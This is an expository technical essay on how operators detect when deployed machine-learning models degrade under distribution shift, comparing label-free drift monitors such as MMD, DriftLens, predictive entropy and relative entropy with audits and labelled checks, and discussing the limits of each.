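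The least biased substitute is an audit, in which the operator picks cases at random and pays to find out their true states. The choice doesn't depend on the code, so the sample has no selection bias, but it is usually small. If the depot opened 500 random parcels and read the addresses, it could estimate its frozen-decoder loss to within about an eighth of a bit at 95% confidence. That is precise enough to detect dust, which raises the loss by 0.95 bits. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, however, 500 audited cases would include only about 25 sick people. The operator can find more of them by auditing high-risk codes more often, then give each of those cases a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling. Audits also show how often the cheaper labels are wrong, which the operator must know to correct for clerical errors. Even an audit cannot determine some states directly. A clinic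 cannot biopsy healthy women at random, for example, so it would have to follow a random sample of them for longer instead.

### When the model decides which outcomes anyone sees

A bank only learns whether a borrower repays if it grants the loan. Such labels are called selective labels. If a model makes the decision, its output determines which true states can be observed. Breast screening has a similar problem, since women usually have a biopsy only after a reader or an algorithm has found something suspicious.

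Suppose an encoder gives loan applicants one of three codes, all equally common, with default rates of 5%, 20% and 60%. The state ambiguity across all applicants is 0.66 bits. If the bank approves only the two safer groups, the ambiguity among cases with known outcomes is 0.50 bits. If it later approves only the safest group, the ambiguity falls to 0.29 bits, although neither the encoder nor the applicants have changed. Mutual information falls by a larger proportion, from 0.20 bits across all applicants to 0.04 among those approved under the first policy and zero under the second, because every approved applicant then has the same code.

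Reweighting can correct some of this. If approval depends only on the code, the default rates within the two approved groups are correct, and the bank can weight them by each code's share of all applicants. If loan officers also overrule the model based on an interview, the approved applicants may be safer than others with the same code, and reweighting by code won't correct for that difference.

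No weighting can recover the default rate of the group that never gets a loan. If that rate fell from 60% to 20%, the bank's records would look the same, and it would keep refusing people who would have repaid. *Learning to Test* proves a related result for safety tests. When too many new cases fall outside the range where anyone has observed outcomes, a safe system and an unsafe one can produce identical data. Any test that raises a false alarm for the safe system at most 10% of the time will then catch the unsafe one at most 10% of the time.

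The bank can get the missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves one in fifty, each of those loans gets a weight of 50 in the calculation. These labels are expensive because 60% of the loans default, and a hospital couldn't run the same experiment by withholding treatment.

### Why codes without labels are not enough

Every input to a deployed model produces a code, so an operator may have millions of codes and no labels. The distribution of the codes is a mixture:

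p(z) = Σ p(s) p(z | s)

Methods for label shift use this equation to find p(s), the mix of states. They take p(z | s) from labelled data at release and assume that it hasn't changed. But the within-state dispersion is the entropy of p(z | s), so an operator can't use these methods to find out whether that dispersion has changed. In most of the failures described so far, p(z | s) does change.

In the pneumonia example, a shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, and 10% of patients have pneumonia, so 17% of X-rays show a shadow. Later the share rises to 24%. If the shadow's relation to the disease is unchanged, 20% of patients now have pneumonia, and the code carries 0.28 bits about the diagnosis instead of 0.16. If instead the rate of pneumonia is still 10% and a new scanner produces shadows in about 18% of patients without pneumonia, the code carries only 0.12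 bits. The hospital would see the same 24% in both cases, and more X-rays wouldn't show which change had happened.

*Learning to Test* assumes a fixed p(z | s) and then works out what happens if the assumption is wrong. In its spring experiment, the strength and frequency of the force vary at random. At deployment, the operator sees these two settings but not how the weight moves, and wants to know whether more than 10% of runs violate a limit on its movement. An encoder trained on earlier runs turns the settings into a single number. The method then builds a reference distribution of codes in which 5% of runs are violations, the middle of the permitted range, and measures how far the new codes lie from it. If p(z | s) is fixed,

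distance = |p − 0.05| × D

where p is the share of violations and D is the distance between the codes of safe runs and those of violations. For any p between 0 and 10%, the distance is at most 0.05 × D, so the program raises an alarm above that value, with an allowance for sampling error.

As noted earlier, a drift of average size δ in the codes of the two classes shifts the inferred share of violations by at most δ / D. With enough data, the test will therefore catch an unsafe system if

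δ < (p − 0.1) × D

When D is 0.8, the test can tolerate a drift of up to 0.12 if 25% of runs violate the limit, but only 0.016 if 12% do. An operator who knows an upper bound on the drift can raise the threshold by that amount to prevent false alarms, but the test will then miss more systems close to the limit.

In simulations of the spring and a pendulum, the test raised false alarms in 13 to 14% of trials, against a target of 10%, and missed at most 2% of the dangerous shifts chosen for comparison. A test that compared the raw settings raised a false alarm in every harmless trial. Because the researchers could simulate the true states, they could also measure the drift. Under two harmless shifts, it averaged less than 0.8 times the alarm threshold. But when the force grew stronger, the codes of violations drifted by 9 to 20 times the threshold, or 45% to 100% of the distance between the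 classes. The paper attributes the test's early alarms in that experiment to this drift, not to a rise in violations.

The paper's third benchmark, a simulated power grid, gives no evidence on this point because it changed only the proportion of stable and unstable runs, which kept p(z | s) fixed by design. In a real deployment, the operator can't check the assumption that p(z | s) stays fixed without knowing the true states. The paper leaves bounding the drift with a small labelled sample to future work.

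### Can the hidden state be reconstructed?

A more ambitious idea is to train a model to infer the hidden causes of the data without labels. For nonlinear systems this is impossible without further information, even with unlimited data. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with establishing this problem in 1999 for hidden causes that are independent of one another.

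Suppose two independent hidden numbers, tumour size and tissue density, determine each mammogram, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (size + density)/√2 and (size − density)/√2 are then also independent and standard normal. A model that uses these mixtures fits the images exactly as well as one that uses size and density, because it can convert the mixtures back before it generates the image. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects every model of this kind in which the hidden variables have a single, unchanging distribution.

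Side information can remove most of the ambiguity. If tumours at a second clinic vary twice as much in size while density varies as before, the two mixtures have a correlation of 0.6 in that clinic. A program that requires independence within each clinic will reject them and keep size and density. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the side information could be the time of the observation, earlier data points, a noisy class label or almost anything else observed alongside the input. It has to change the distribution of the hidden variables in sufficiently varied ways, and the hidden variables have to be independent once it is known. Their method then recovers the hidden variables, although their order remains unknown and each one may be separately rescaled or bent. In some cases, they may also be linearly mixed. On synthetic data, the method closely approximated the true hidden variables,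 but a standard model without side information did not.

These remaining uncertainties don't affect mutual information, which is unchanged by any reversible relabelling. But the operator can't tell whether a frozen decoder is right without knowing which variable is tumour size.

The larger obstacle is that the theory of Khemakhem and colleagues assumes a fixed sensor. Side information changes the distribution of the hidden variables, but not the function that turns them into an image. Using the date as side information therefore works if the patients change from month to month, but the assumption fails if the scanner changes. The same assumption limits the methods for label shift.

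### Test-beds with a known state

Real deployments rarely reveal the true state, so researchers can first test their measurements on artificial processes whose state they know. One option is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For example, a process might repeat the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. The hidden state is the position in this cycle. An observer who knows the pattern but not the position starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After one symbol the uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and if the first two symbols are both 1, it is zero, because the second must have been R.

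The observer's current probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and T is the table of probabilities for emitting symbol x and moving between states, then the new belief state is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

The average entropy of the belief state is H(S | X), where S is the true state and X is the symbols seen so far. No code computed from those symbols can have a lower state ambiguity, so a researcher can calculate the exact lower limit and check an estimator against it.

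In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the network's internal vectors. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64-number vectors. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states, the pattern collapsed to a point.

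Another process had 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. A network trained only to predict the next symbol could have merged these states, but it represented them separately. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only weakly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). Recovering the belief states required all layers together, so monitoring only the final layer would overestimate how much information about them the network had lost. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and interprets attention as the step that builds it in transformers.

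Large language models can form representations of belief states for processes that appear only in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Once the predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Overwriting the relevant part of the models' internal vectors with an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, so the models were using that part. But probes also recovered belief states for similar processes that had not generated the sequence, and more accurately than the true belief states alone would allow. Accurate decoding therefore doesn't prove that a model represents one particular belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents, again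 by computing the correct beliefs first and then looking for them in the network.

A second group of test-beds asks whether a model's behaviour depends on the state that a probe can read. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the street map determines the current intersection. They used two tests based on sequences of future turns:

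- The compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid for only one of them.

Failing the compression test is similar to harmful within-state dispersion, and failing the distinction test is similar to state ambiguity, but both tests measure behaviour rather than entropy. Scores run from 0 to 1. The distinction scores in the table are recall, the share of distinguishing continuations that the model finds.

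| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the intersection from their vectors. But with random detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest paths, while it stayed at 99% for the model trained on random walks. A low H(S | Z) therefore shows that the state is available in the code, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games did about equally well on older tests, but only the model trained on synthetic games did well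 on the compression and distinction tests.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what models do with a small amount of new data. They took a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately and trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If it had represented the orbits in terms of Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a meaningless law that changed with the sample of solar systems. They also point out that when many versions of the state can be read from a network's vectors, an ordinary probe can't determine which one the network uses.

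These worlds would be a good place to test a drift monitor. A researcher could change the process after training, calculate the true change in ambiguity and compare it with the monitor's estimate. However, the worlds are small, and an estimator that works on street maps may fail on X-rays.

### Watching for surprise instead

For systems that act over time, the next observation can partly take the place of the true state. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, predicts each measurement. The difference between prediction and measurement is called the innovation, and a run of large innovations means the filter's model no longer fits. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that answers questions by searching for passages of text.

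The agent's internal state is a vector, which also serves as its prediction of the next passage. The innovation ν is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this vector and the embedding of the passage it actually receives. The drift score is the average over the last three steps of

ν² / (typical size of ν² in normal operation)

The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in normal operation. Or tested this in 120 episodes of 30 steps each, misdirecting the search tool from the fifth step on so that it returned genuine passages about a different question. The full system raised an alarm in 79.2% of the episodes, after 7.8 steps on average, but returned to stable operation in only 3% of those episodes.

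An agent without the recovery system set off the alarm in only 7% of episodes. It adapted to the wrong passages, so they soon stopped being surprising, and its drift score fell while its internal state moved further from the original question. The size of the gap between the two agents is puzzling, because in the published algorithm the recovery system acts only after an alarm, so they should behave alike until then. To tell harmful adaptation from real stability, Or uses a separate measure, the distance between the current state and the state at the start of the task.

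The score therefore measures whether the evidence matches the agent's expectations. As Or acknowledges, it does not measure correctness, since both can be wrong together. In the depot, a monitor that predicted the next sticker's colour would not detect that north and south had exchanged colours, because every colour would be as common as before. The method also needs a system that predicts what it will observe next, which a classifier that reads one mammogram at a time does not do. The experiment covers only one kind of task, with an agent that was not built to answer its questions well.

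## How much do monitors without labels detect?

Many monitors do not need true states. They compare a model's current inputs, codes or outputs with those from a reference window, and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain. Some are fast enough to run on every batch of data. Because they measure change rather than accuracy, they can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the codes, and can miss a serious loss of accuracy that leaves each code as frequent as it was at release.

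### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does this by comparing pairs of vectors. A function k, the kernel, gives each pair a similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. For a set of old vectors and a set of new ones,

MMD² = average k within the old set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets

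If both sets come from the same distribution, vectors are about as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. To see how large MMD² can get by chance, the program pools the vectors, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates it, usually several hundred times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as high as the original.

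A classifier test trains a second model to tell old vectors from new ones, then measures its accuracy on held-out vectors. If the accuracy is reliably above 50%, the two sets differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is simpler. It finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a single number. For a vector, the program repeats the test on each number with a stricter threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the KS test to a classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings, because the embeddings can move while the distribution of scores stays the same.

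The parcel depot has only four codes, so we can calculate what these tests would find with unlimited data. Let k be 1 for identical codes and 0 for different ones. MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in the codes' probabilities.

| | Dust | Shared sticker | Swapped stickers | Sale | Flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Best possible accuracy of a classifier test | 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
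| Mean predictive entropy (bits; 0.63 at release) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Old decoder's accuracy (90% at release) | 70% | 68% | 47% | 90% | 90% |

Scores on both tests are highest for the sale and the lamp, which do no harm, and don't change for the swapped stickers, which do the most. A kernel that gave the bright and dim versions of a code a similarity of 0.9 would reduce the lamp's MMD² from 0.13 to 0.01. Choosing a kernel therefore requires guessing in advance which differences matter.

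### "Failing Loudly" and its successors

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison of such tests. They altered images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), for instance by adding noise or removing examples of one class. They then reduced each image to a few numbers, with methods ranging from random projections to a trained classifier's outputs, and applied two-sample tests to the results. Tests on the classifier's outputs did best overall. In the mammography experiments by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, however, tests on internal features detected far more scanner changes than a test on outputs did, so the best layer to monitor seems to depend on the shift.

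Rabanser and colleagues also recognised that many shifts are harmless, and proposed a way to check for harm. The operator runs a classifier test, asks an expert to label the images that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and measures the model's accuracy on them. This requires only a few labels. But the selected images are the least typical, so the check probably overstates the damage to the whole stream.

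Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced three of the tests, with detection rates that differed from the original ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. The KS test on raw pixels typically detected noise with 50 images when the noise affected every image, but needed 10,000 when it affected only a tenth of them. With 1,000 images, MMD detected 60% of the shifts that removed examples of a class from the handwritten digits and 27% of those in CIFAR-10. It detected only 7% of the adversarial shifts in CIFAR-10, which make tiny changes to the pixels to cause a classifier to fail.

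Default settings can also make a monitor miss drift. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated daily monitoring of a 14-feature dataset on people's incomes and gradually raised everyone's age by up to 20 years. The KS test, which checks each feature separately, detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. MMD with its default kernel detected almost none, probably because age contributes little to the distance between two whole records. Singh did not measure whether the change affected a model's accuracy.

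### DriftLens

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, developed DriftLens, a monitor for classifiers of text, images and sound. It summarises the embeddings from the reference data by their mean μ and covariance Σ, usually after compressing each embedding to 150 numbers. It does the same for each new window of data and calculates the Fréchet distance between the two summaries:

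distance = ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² + trace( Σ_old + Σ_new − 2√(Σ_old Σ_new) )

For vectors with a single number, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the distance is 2.

DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data without drift, calculates each one's distance from the reference, discards the highest 1% and uses the largest remaining distance as the threshold. It repeats the calculation for each predicted class to show the operator which classes changed most. These classes are the model's own predictions, so the distances within them are not within-state measures in the sense of H(Z | S). For example, if the model starts to label sea views as glaciers, the "glacier" group changes even though real glaciers look the same.

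Because DriftLens stores only a summary of the reference data, it runs almost as fast with a large reference set as with a small one. Once the embeddings were computed, it took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, even with 500,000 reference vectors. It was at least five times faster than the four other tests in the comparison.

Greco and colleagues measured detection in 17 combinations of dataset and classifier. They simulated drift by adding a class the model had never seen, blurring images, or including people missing from the training data, such as male nurses. Drift affected 5 to 20% of each drifted window. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on windows with drift and accuracy on windows without it, so a monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero. DriftLens averaged 0.82 on larger datasets and 0.92 on smaller ones, while the best of the other tests averaged 0.57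 and 0.69.

The gap may partly reflect how the researchers set up the other tests. DriftLens's threshold came from data the classifier had not trained on, while the other tests compared new embeddings with those of the training data and used a standard significance level. Networks often produce slightly different embeddings for examples they trained on than for new ones, and a sensitive test could flag that difference as drift. Two of the tests did raise many false alarms, especially with large windows.

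This method also misses some changes, because it uses only means and covariances. Suppose a code follows a standard normal distribution at release and later takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the distance is zero, although almost every code has changed.

In simulated streams, the distance had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the share of drifted samples, which measures the amount of change rather than lost accuracy. The two are nearly the same when the drift is a new class, because the model gets every example of an unknown class wrong. They can differ for blurred images or unfamiliar accents, which the model may still classify correctly.

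### Predictive entropy

A classifier's output probabilities provide another signal without any extra model. If q(s | z) is the probability the decoder gives to state s after code z, its predictive entropy for that code is

−Σ q(s | z) log₂ q(s | z)

and a monitor tracks the average over recent inputs. At first sight this looks like the state ambiguity H(S | Z), and the two are equal if the decoder's probabilities are correct. But a frozen decoder's probabilities describe the relation between codes and states at release. In the depot, the decoder always gives 90% to its preferred region and divides the rest equally, whichever code it receives. Its predictive entropy is therefore 0.63 bits before and after every change in the table, including the dust, which raises the true ambiguity to 1.36 bits.

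Confident mistakes can make prediction entropy fall. Suppose an encoder reduces each X-ray to one number, −1 or 1, and the decoder turns 1 into an 88% chance of disease and −1 into an 88% chance of health. These probabilities are correct at release. A new scanner then increases the contrast, which doubles the codes to −2 and 2, and introduces errors, so their signs are right only 70% of the time. A standard logistic decoder now gives its preferred answer a probability of 98%, so entropy falls even though accuracy has dropped from 88% to 70%.

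| | At release | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predictive entropy (bits) | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| True state ambiguity (bits) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Frozen-decoder loss (bits) | 0.53 | 1.76 |

An operator who watched only for rising predictive entropy would conclude that the model had become more reliable. An alarm for changes in either direction would detect the new scanner, but it would also go off for a scanner that increased contrast without causing errors.

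### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

None of the depot's monitors detects the dust or the swapped stickers, and better tests that used only the codes would not detect them either. In a pure concept shift, such as the swapped stickers, even the inputs contain no sign of the change, and the proof is short.

Let f be a frozen encoder. In a pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, P_t(x) = P_0(x), and only the states that go with those inputs change. The new probability of a code z is

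P_t(z) = the sum of P_t(x) over all x for which f(x) = z

= the sum of P_0(x) over the same x

= P_0(z)

A label-free monitor takes n codes and decides whether to raise an alarm, perhaps with the help of random numbers, as in the permutation test for MMD. If the cases are independent, those n codes have the same joint distribution with the shift as without it. So

P(alarm | concept shift) = P(alarm | no shift) = the false-alarm rate

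When a shift leaves the distributions of a model's raw inputs, representations and outputs unchanged, a test of the representations with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time, however many cases it uses and however much harm the shift does. Adding the raw inputs or the outputs to the test makes no difference.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) illustrates the limit with simulated changes in credit data. Changing only the record of who defaulted left every label-free measure, including predictive entropy, exactly at its baseline in all monitoring windows. When the features also changed, flipping 2 to 20% of the labels had no additional effect. These results were inevitable because the measures do not use labels, and the paper presents them as a check on the software rather than a discovery. In *Causal Parametric Drift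 Simulation* (2026), a program gradually weakened the link between interference with work and treatment over 20 steps. Alarms based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure derived from relative entropy, went off occasionally before the link changed and did not become more frequent as it weakened.

Pullu and colleagues tested drift detectors on five families of artificial data streams in which the relation of labels to inputs changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Tests that compared categories one column at a time, including relative entropy, detected no shifts in four of the families, and detected them in the fifth only because of a fault in the program that generated the data. MMD detected the shifts in all five, but it was given the true class as an extra column. Pullu and colleagues suggest that a model's own output could fill this column in deployment. A frozen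 model's output depends only on the input, so the column would not help detect these shifts.

Dust is different because it changes the photographs. A monitor of the photographs could detect it, but the encoder's output no longer contains the evidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any compression can hide a shift in this way, but speculate that this is extremely unlikely unless somebody intends it. That is plausible for vectors with hundreds of numbers, because dust would probably alter at least some of them. It is less plausible for a monitor that receives only the most probable class.

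### Retraining when relative entropy rises

Relative entropy is one of the oldest drift scores in industry, usually in the form of the population stability index (PSI). PSI sorts a feature's values into bins and adds the relative entropy from old to new data to that from new to old. With few samples, it is mostly noise. In Singh's simulation without drift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records per day, and on none with 300. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

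Shikhman's retraining trigger, introduced earlier, avoids bins. The program places a small bump of probability on each recent feature vector and adds the bumps together to get a density p̂. It has a reference density q̂ from the last retraining, and estimates relative entropy as

D̂ = average over recent vectors x of [ ln p̂(x) − ln q̂(x) ]

Each vector lies at the centre of its own bump in p̂, which tends to make the estimate too high. A constant error cancels, however, because the alarm depends on a rise above the running average.

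Each input in Shikhman's synthetic stream consists of two numbers whose mean and variance drift while the class boundary rotates. The table compares the trigger with retraining at every step.

| Stream | Retrainings with the trigger | Share of steps | Log loss with the trigger | Log loss with constant retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 15.0% | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Stock market | 90 | 2.0% | 0.702 | 0.698 |
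| Wikipedia views | 68 | 2.7% | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Heartbeats | 76 | 1.5% | 0.322 | 0.129 |

Shikhman claims in the abstract that the trigger performed nearly as well as constant retraining on the first three streams, with "one to two orders of magnitude" fewer retrainings. On the synthetic stream, the reduction was smaller, about a factor of seven. The stock-market result shows little because a constant forecast of 50% beats both classifiers.

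Shikhman's program also ran a classifier that never retrained after release, but the results table omits it. Without that comparison, the close match on the synthetic and Wikipedia streams could mean either that the trigger prompted retraining at good times or that the timing hardly mattered.

The number of retrainings doesn't show whether the trigger responded to drift either. Normally distributed noise would exceed the trigger's threshold of two standard deviations at about 2% of steps, and the program retrained at 1.5 to 2.7% of steps on the three real streams. A control that retrained equally often at random times would show whether the trigger was responding to more than noise.

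A model's accuracy after retraining is also not a good measure of how well a monitor detects drift. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed drifts but more false alarms. A trigger that fires too often can therefore look successful if the evaluation doesn't account for the resources used in retraining.

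The heartbeats are the only stream with a large gap. Shikhman's explanation is that differences between patients hid the changes that mattered. Constant retraining may also have helped if the recordings ran one patient after another, because a classifier that retrained at every step could adapt to each patient in turn, while the triggered one retrained only 76 times in about 5,000 steps.

The trigger needs no labels, but retraining the classifier does. An operator who already has those labels can calculate the frozen-decoder loss directly instead of inferring it from relative entropy. The method makes more sense for an operator who buys labels only after an alarm, and that operator depends on the alarm going off when the model is failing.

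### Do drift scores predict lost accuracy?

Let e(z) be the probability that the model is wrong when it produces code z. Its error rate is the sum of P(z) e(z) over all codes, and the change since release is

change in error rate = movement + decay

movement = Σ [ P_t(z) − P_0(z) ] e_0(z)

decay = Σ P_t(z) [ e_t(z) − e_0(z) ]

Movement is the effect of cases shifting towards codes where the model was already less reliable, while decay is the effect of the codes becoming less reliable. In the earlier example of early warning, a tenth of patients had a code with a 32% risk of disease, the rest had one with a 2% risk, and the model classified every patient as healthy. If the high-risk code becomes twice as common and the risks stay the same, the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, and movement accounts for the whole increase. In the depot, every code was equally reliable at release, so movement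 is zero for all five changes and any lost accuracy is decay.

An operator can estimate movement without new labels if the current codes also occurred at release, because e_0 was measured then. Estimating decay requires current labels. MMD, the Fréchet distance and relative entropy measure how far P_t(z) lies from P_0(z), which is neither movement nor decay. They give the same weight to a shift between two reliable codes as to a shift from a reliable code to an unreliable one.

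In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared 15 label-free signals with measured changes in accuracy. They tested TabPFN and TabICL, models that read a table of labelled examples as a prompt and predict the labels of new rows without retraining. They used 14 real shifts, such as a change of hospital, and converted images and text into embeddings first. They set every monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. Accuracy fell by at least 7.4 percentage points in seven of the shifts. They classed the other seven as benign; accuracy rose in two of these and fell by at most 4.5 points in the remaining five.

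They also propose a monitor called CALD, which briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's original predictions on the new batch while still classifying a labelled set from release correctly. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the loss on the labelled set stays high. If the new cases are different, the layers can achieve both aims more easily, so an unusually low loss on the labelled set triggers the alarm.

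The table gives average alarm rates and the rank correlation between a monitor's alarm rate and the accuracy loss across the 14 shifts. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this correlation, but it can be calculated from their results. A perfect monitor would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Monitor | Alarm rate, benign shifts | Alarm rate, harmful shifts | Rank correlation with accuracy loss |
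|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 83% | 94% | 0.09 |
| Predictive entropy | 58% | 96% | 0.48 |
| Two-sample test on outputs | 53% | 88% | 0.47 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 65% | 0.72 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 53% | 77% | 0.49 |
| CALD with TabICL | 43% | 95% | 0.49 |

MMD detected nearly all of the harmful shifts, but it raised almost as many alarms for the benign ones. On one income dataset, both MMD and predictive entropy flagged every batch even though the shift raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares a vector's distance from its nearest class with its distance from the data as a whole. It has the highest correlation in the table, but it missed about half of the moderately harmful batches.

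These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 14 shifts. A value of 0.48 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.8. Alarm rates also stop at 100%, so they cannot fully reflect differences between large shifts. CALD's figures probably overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset partly by using the shifted data, which an operator would not have in advance. They also state that CALD does not cover concept shift.

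Drift scores work better for comparing different amounts of the same shift. When Nguyen and colleagues gradually increased the share of an underrepresented group in a set of bird photographs, CALD's ability to tell shifted batches from normal ones rose steadily with the accuracy loss. In a synthetic test, CALD hardly reacted when the inputs moved 0.7 standard deviations in a harmless direction, but it did react at 2.1. High correlations with simulated drift are therefore weak evidence about deployment, where different kinds of shift mix. This limitation applies to the average correlation of 0.94 that Pullu and colleagues report between MMD and strong drift in an online retailer's data. They also created that drift by changing an artificial label column, which the test had access to.

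*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) tested whether a drift score for language-model prompts predicts violations of a risk limit. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, violations were 2.4 percentage points more common when the score was in its highest tenth than otherwise, but on prompts that can provoke toxic text, they were 2.7 to 4.4 points less common. Within each of three real datasets, the rank correlation across shifts between the jump in the score and the violation rate afterwards was between −0.66 and −0.25, so larger jumps tended to precede fewer violations. An unusual prompt can be easy, and the paper concludes that its score measures how unfamiliar a prompt is and should not serve as an alarm.

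## What changes when the model itself is updated?

The encoders in the previous sections were frozen, so any drift came from the world, the sensor or the input pipeline. When developers retrain, fine-tune or compress a model, its vectors can change while carrying the same information. A monitor that compares the new vectors with those from the reference window could still raise an alarm.

### Why coordinates don't carry over

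Suppose an encoder turns each X-ray into two numbers, the first for brightness and the second for the size of a shadow. After retraining, the two numbers have switched places, and so have the output layer's two weights. Every diagnosis stays the same, but a patient whose vector was (5, 1) now has (1, 5). Training does not fix the order of the neurons in a layer, so two runs that start from different random weights will usually end with different orders.

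Retraining can also rotate the vectors, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones. Some recommender systems predict a rating by multiplying a user's vector with a film's vector. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, as *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) notes, so fitting the ratings does not determine the vectors' orientation.

Rotating or rescaling the vectors is reversible, so neither changes the state ambiguity or the mutual information. Rotation also preserves volume, so it leaves differential entropy unchanged. An operator can therefore compare these quantities across versions even when the vectors themselves aren't comparable. Within-state dispersion, however, depends on the scale of the vectors. Rotation alone can also change a binned entropy, because bins aligned with the old axes divide the rotated vectors differently.

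### Comparisons that allow for rotation

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that best fits one version onto the other. The operator runs the same inputs through both models, subtracts each model's average vector, and finds the matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖R z_new − z_old‖², where RᵀR = I

The condition on R allows rotations, reflections and reorderings but no stretching. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ z_old z_newᵀ. Any remaining distance comes from a change in the shape of the cloud, not its orientation.

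Companies can use the same calculation to keep old software working after they update a model. *When Embedding Models Meet* aligns each new version of a regularly retrained model to a fixed reference version, so that systems built on the old vectors can still use it. In its tests on film ratings, a pure rotation worked better than a general linear map, which can also stretch the vectors. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) applies the idea to search engines, where re-encoding a whole database after every update takes a lot of computation. It translates each new query into the old model's space with either a rotation or a simple linear map plus a shift, and can then rescale each coordinate.

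Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. If X and Y hold the centred vectors of the two versions, with one input per row, the linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

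CKA can stay high even when an update removes useful information. Suppose a code has two uncorrelated numbers, brightness with a standard deviation of 3 and the diagnosis with a standard deviation of 1. If an update removes the second number, CKA is still 0.994, because brightness accounts for most of the variation. CKA can also fall when no information is lost. If both numbers start with a standard deviation of 1 and the update multiplies the first by 10, CKA drops to 0.71, although a decoder could undo the change by dividing that number by 10.

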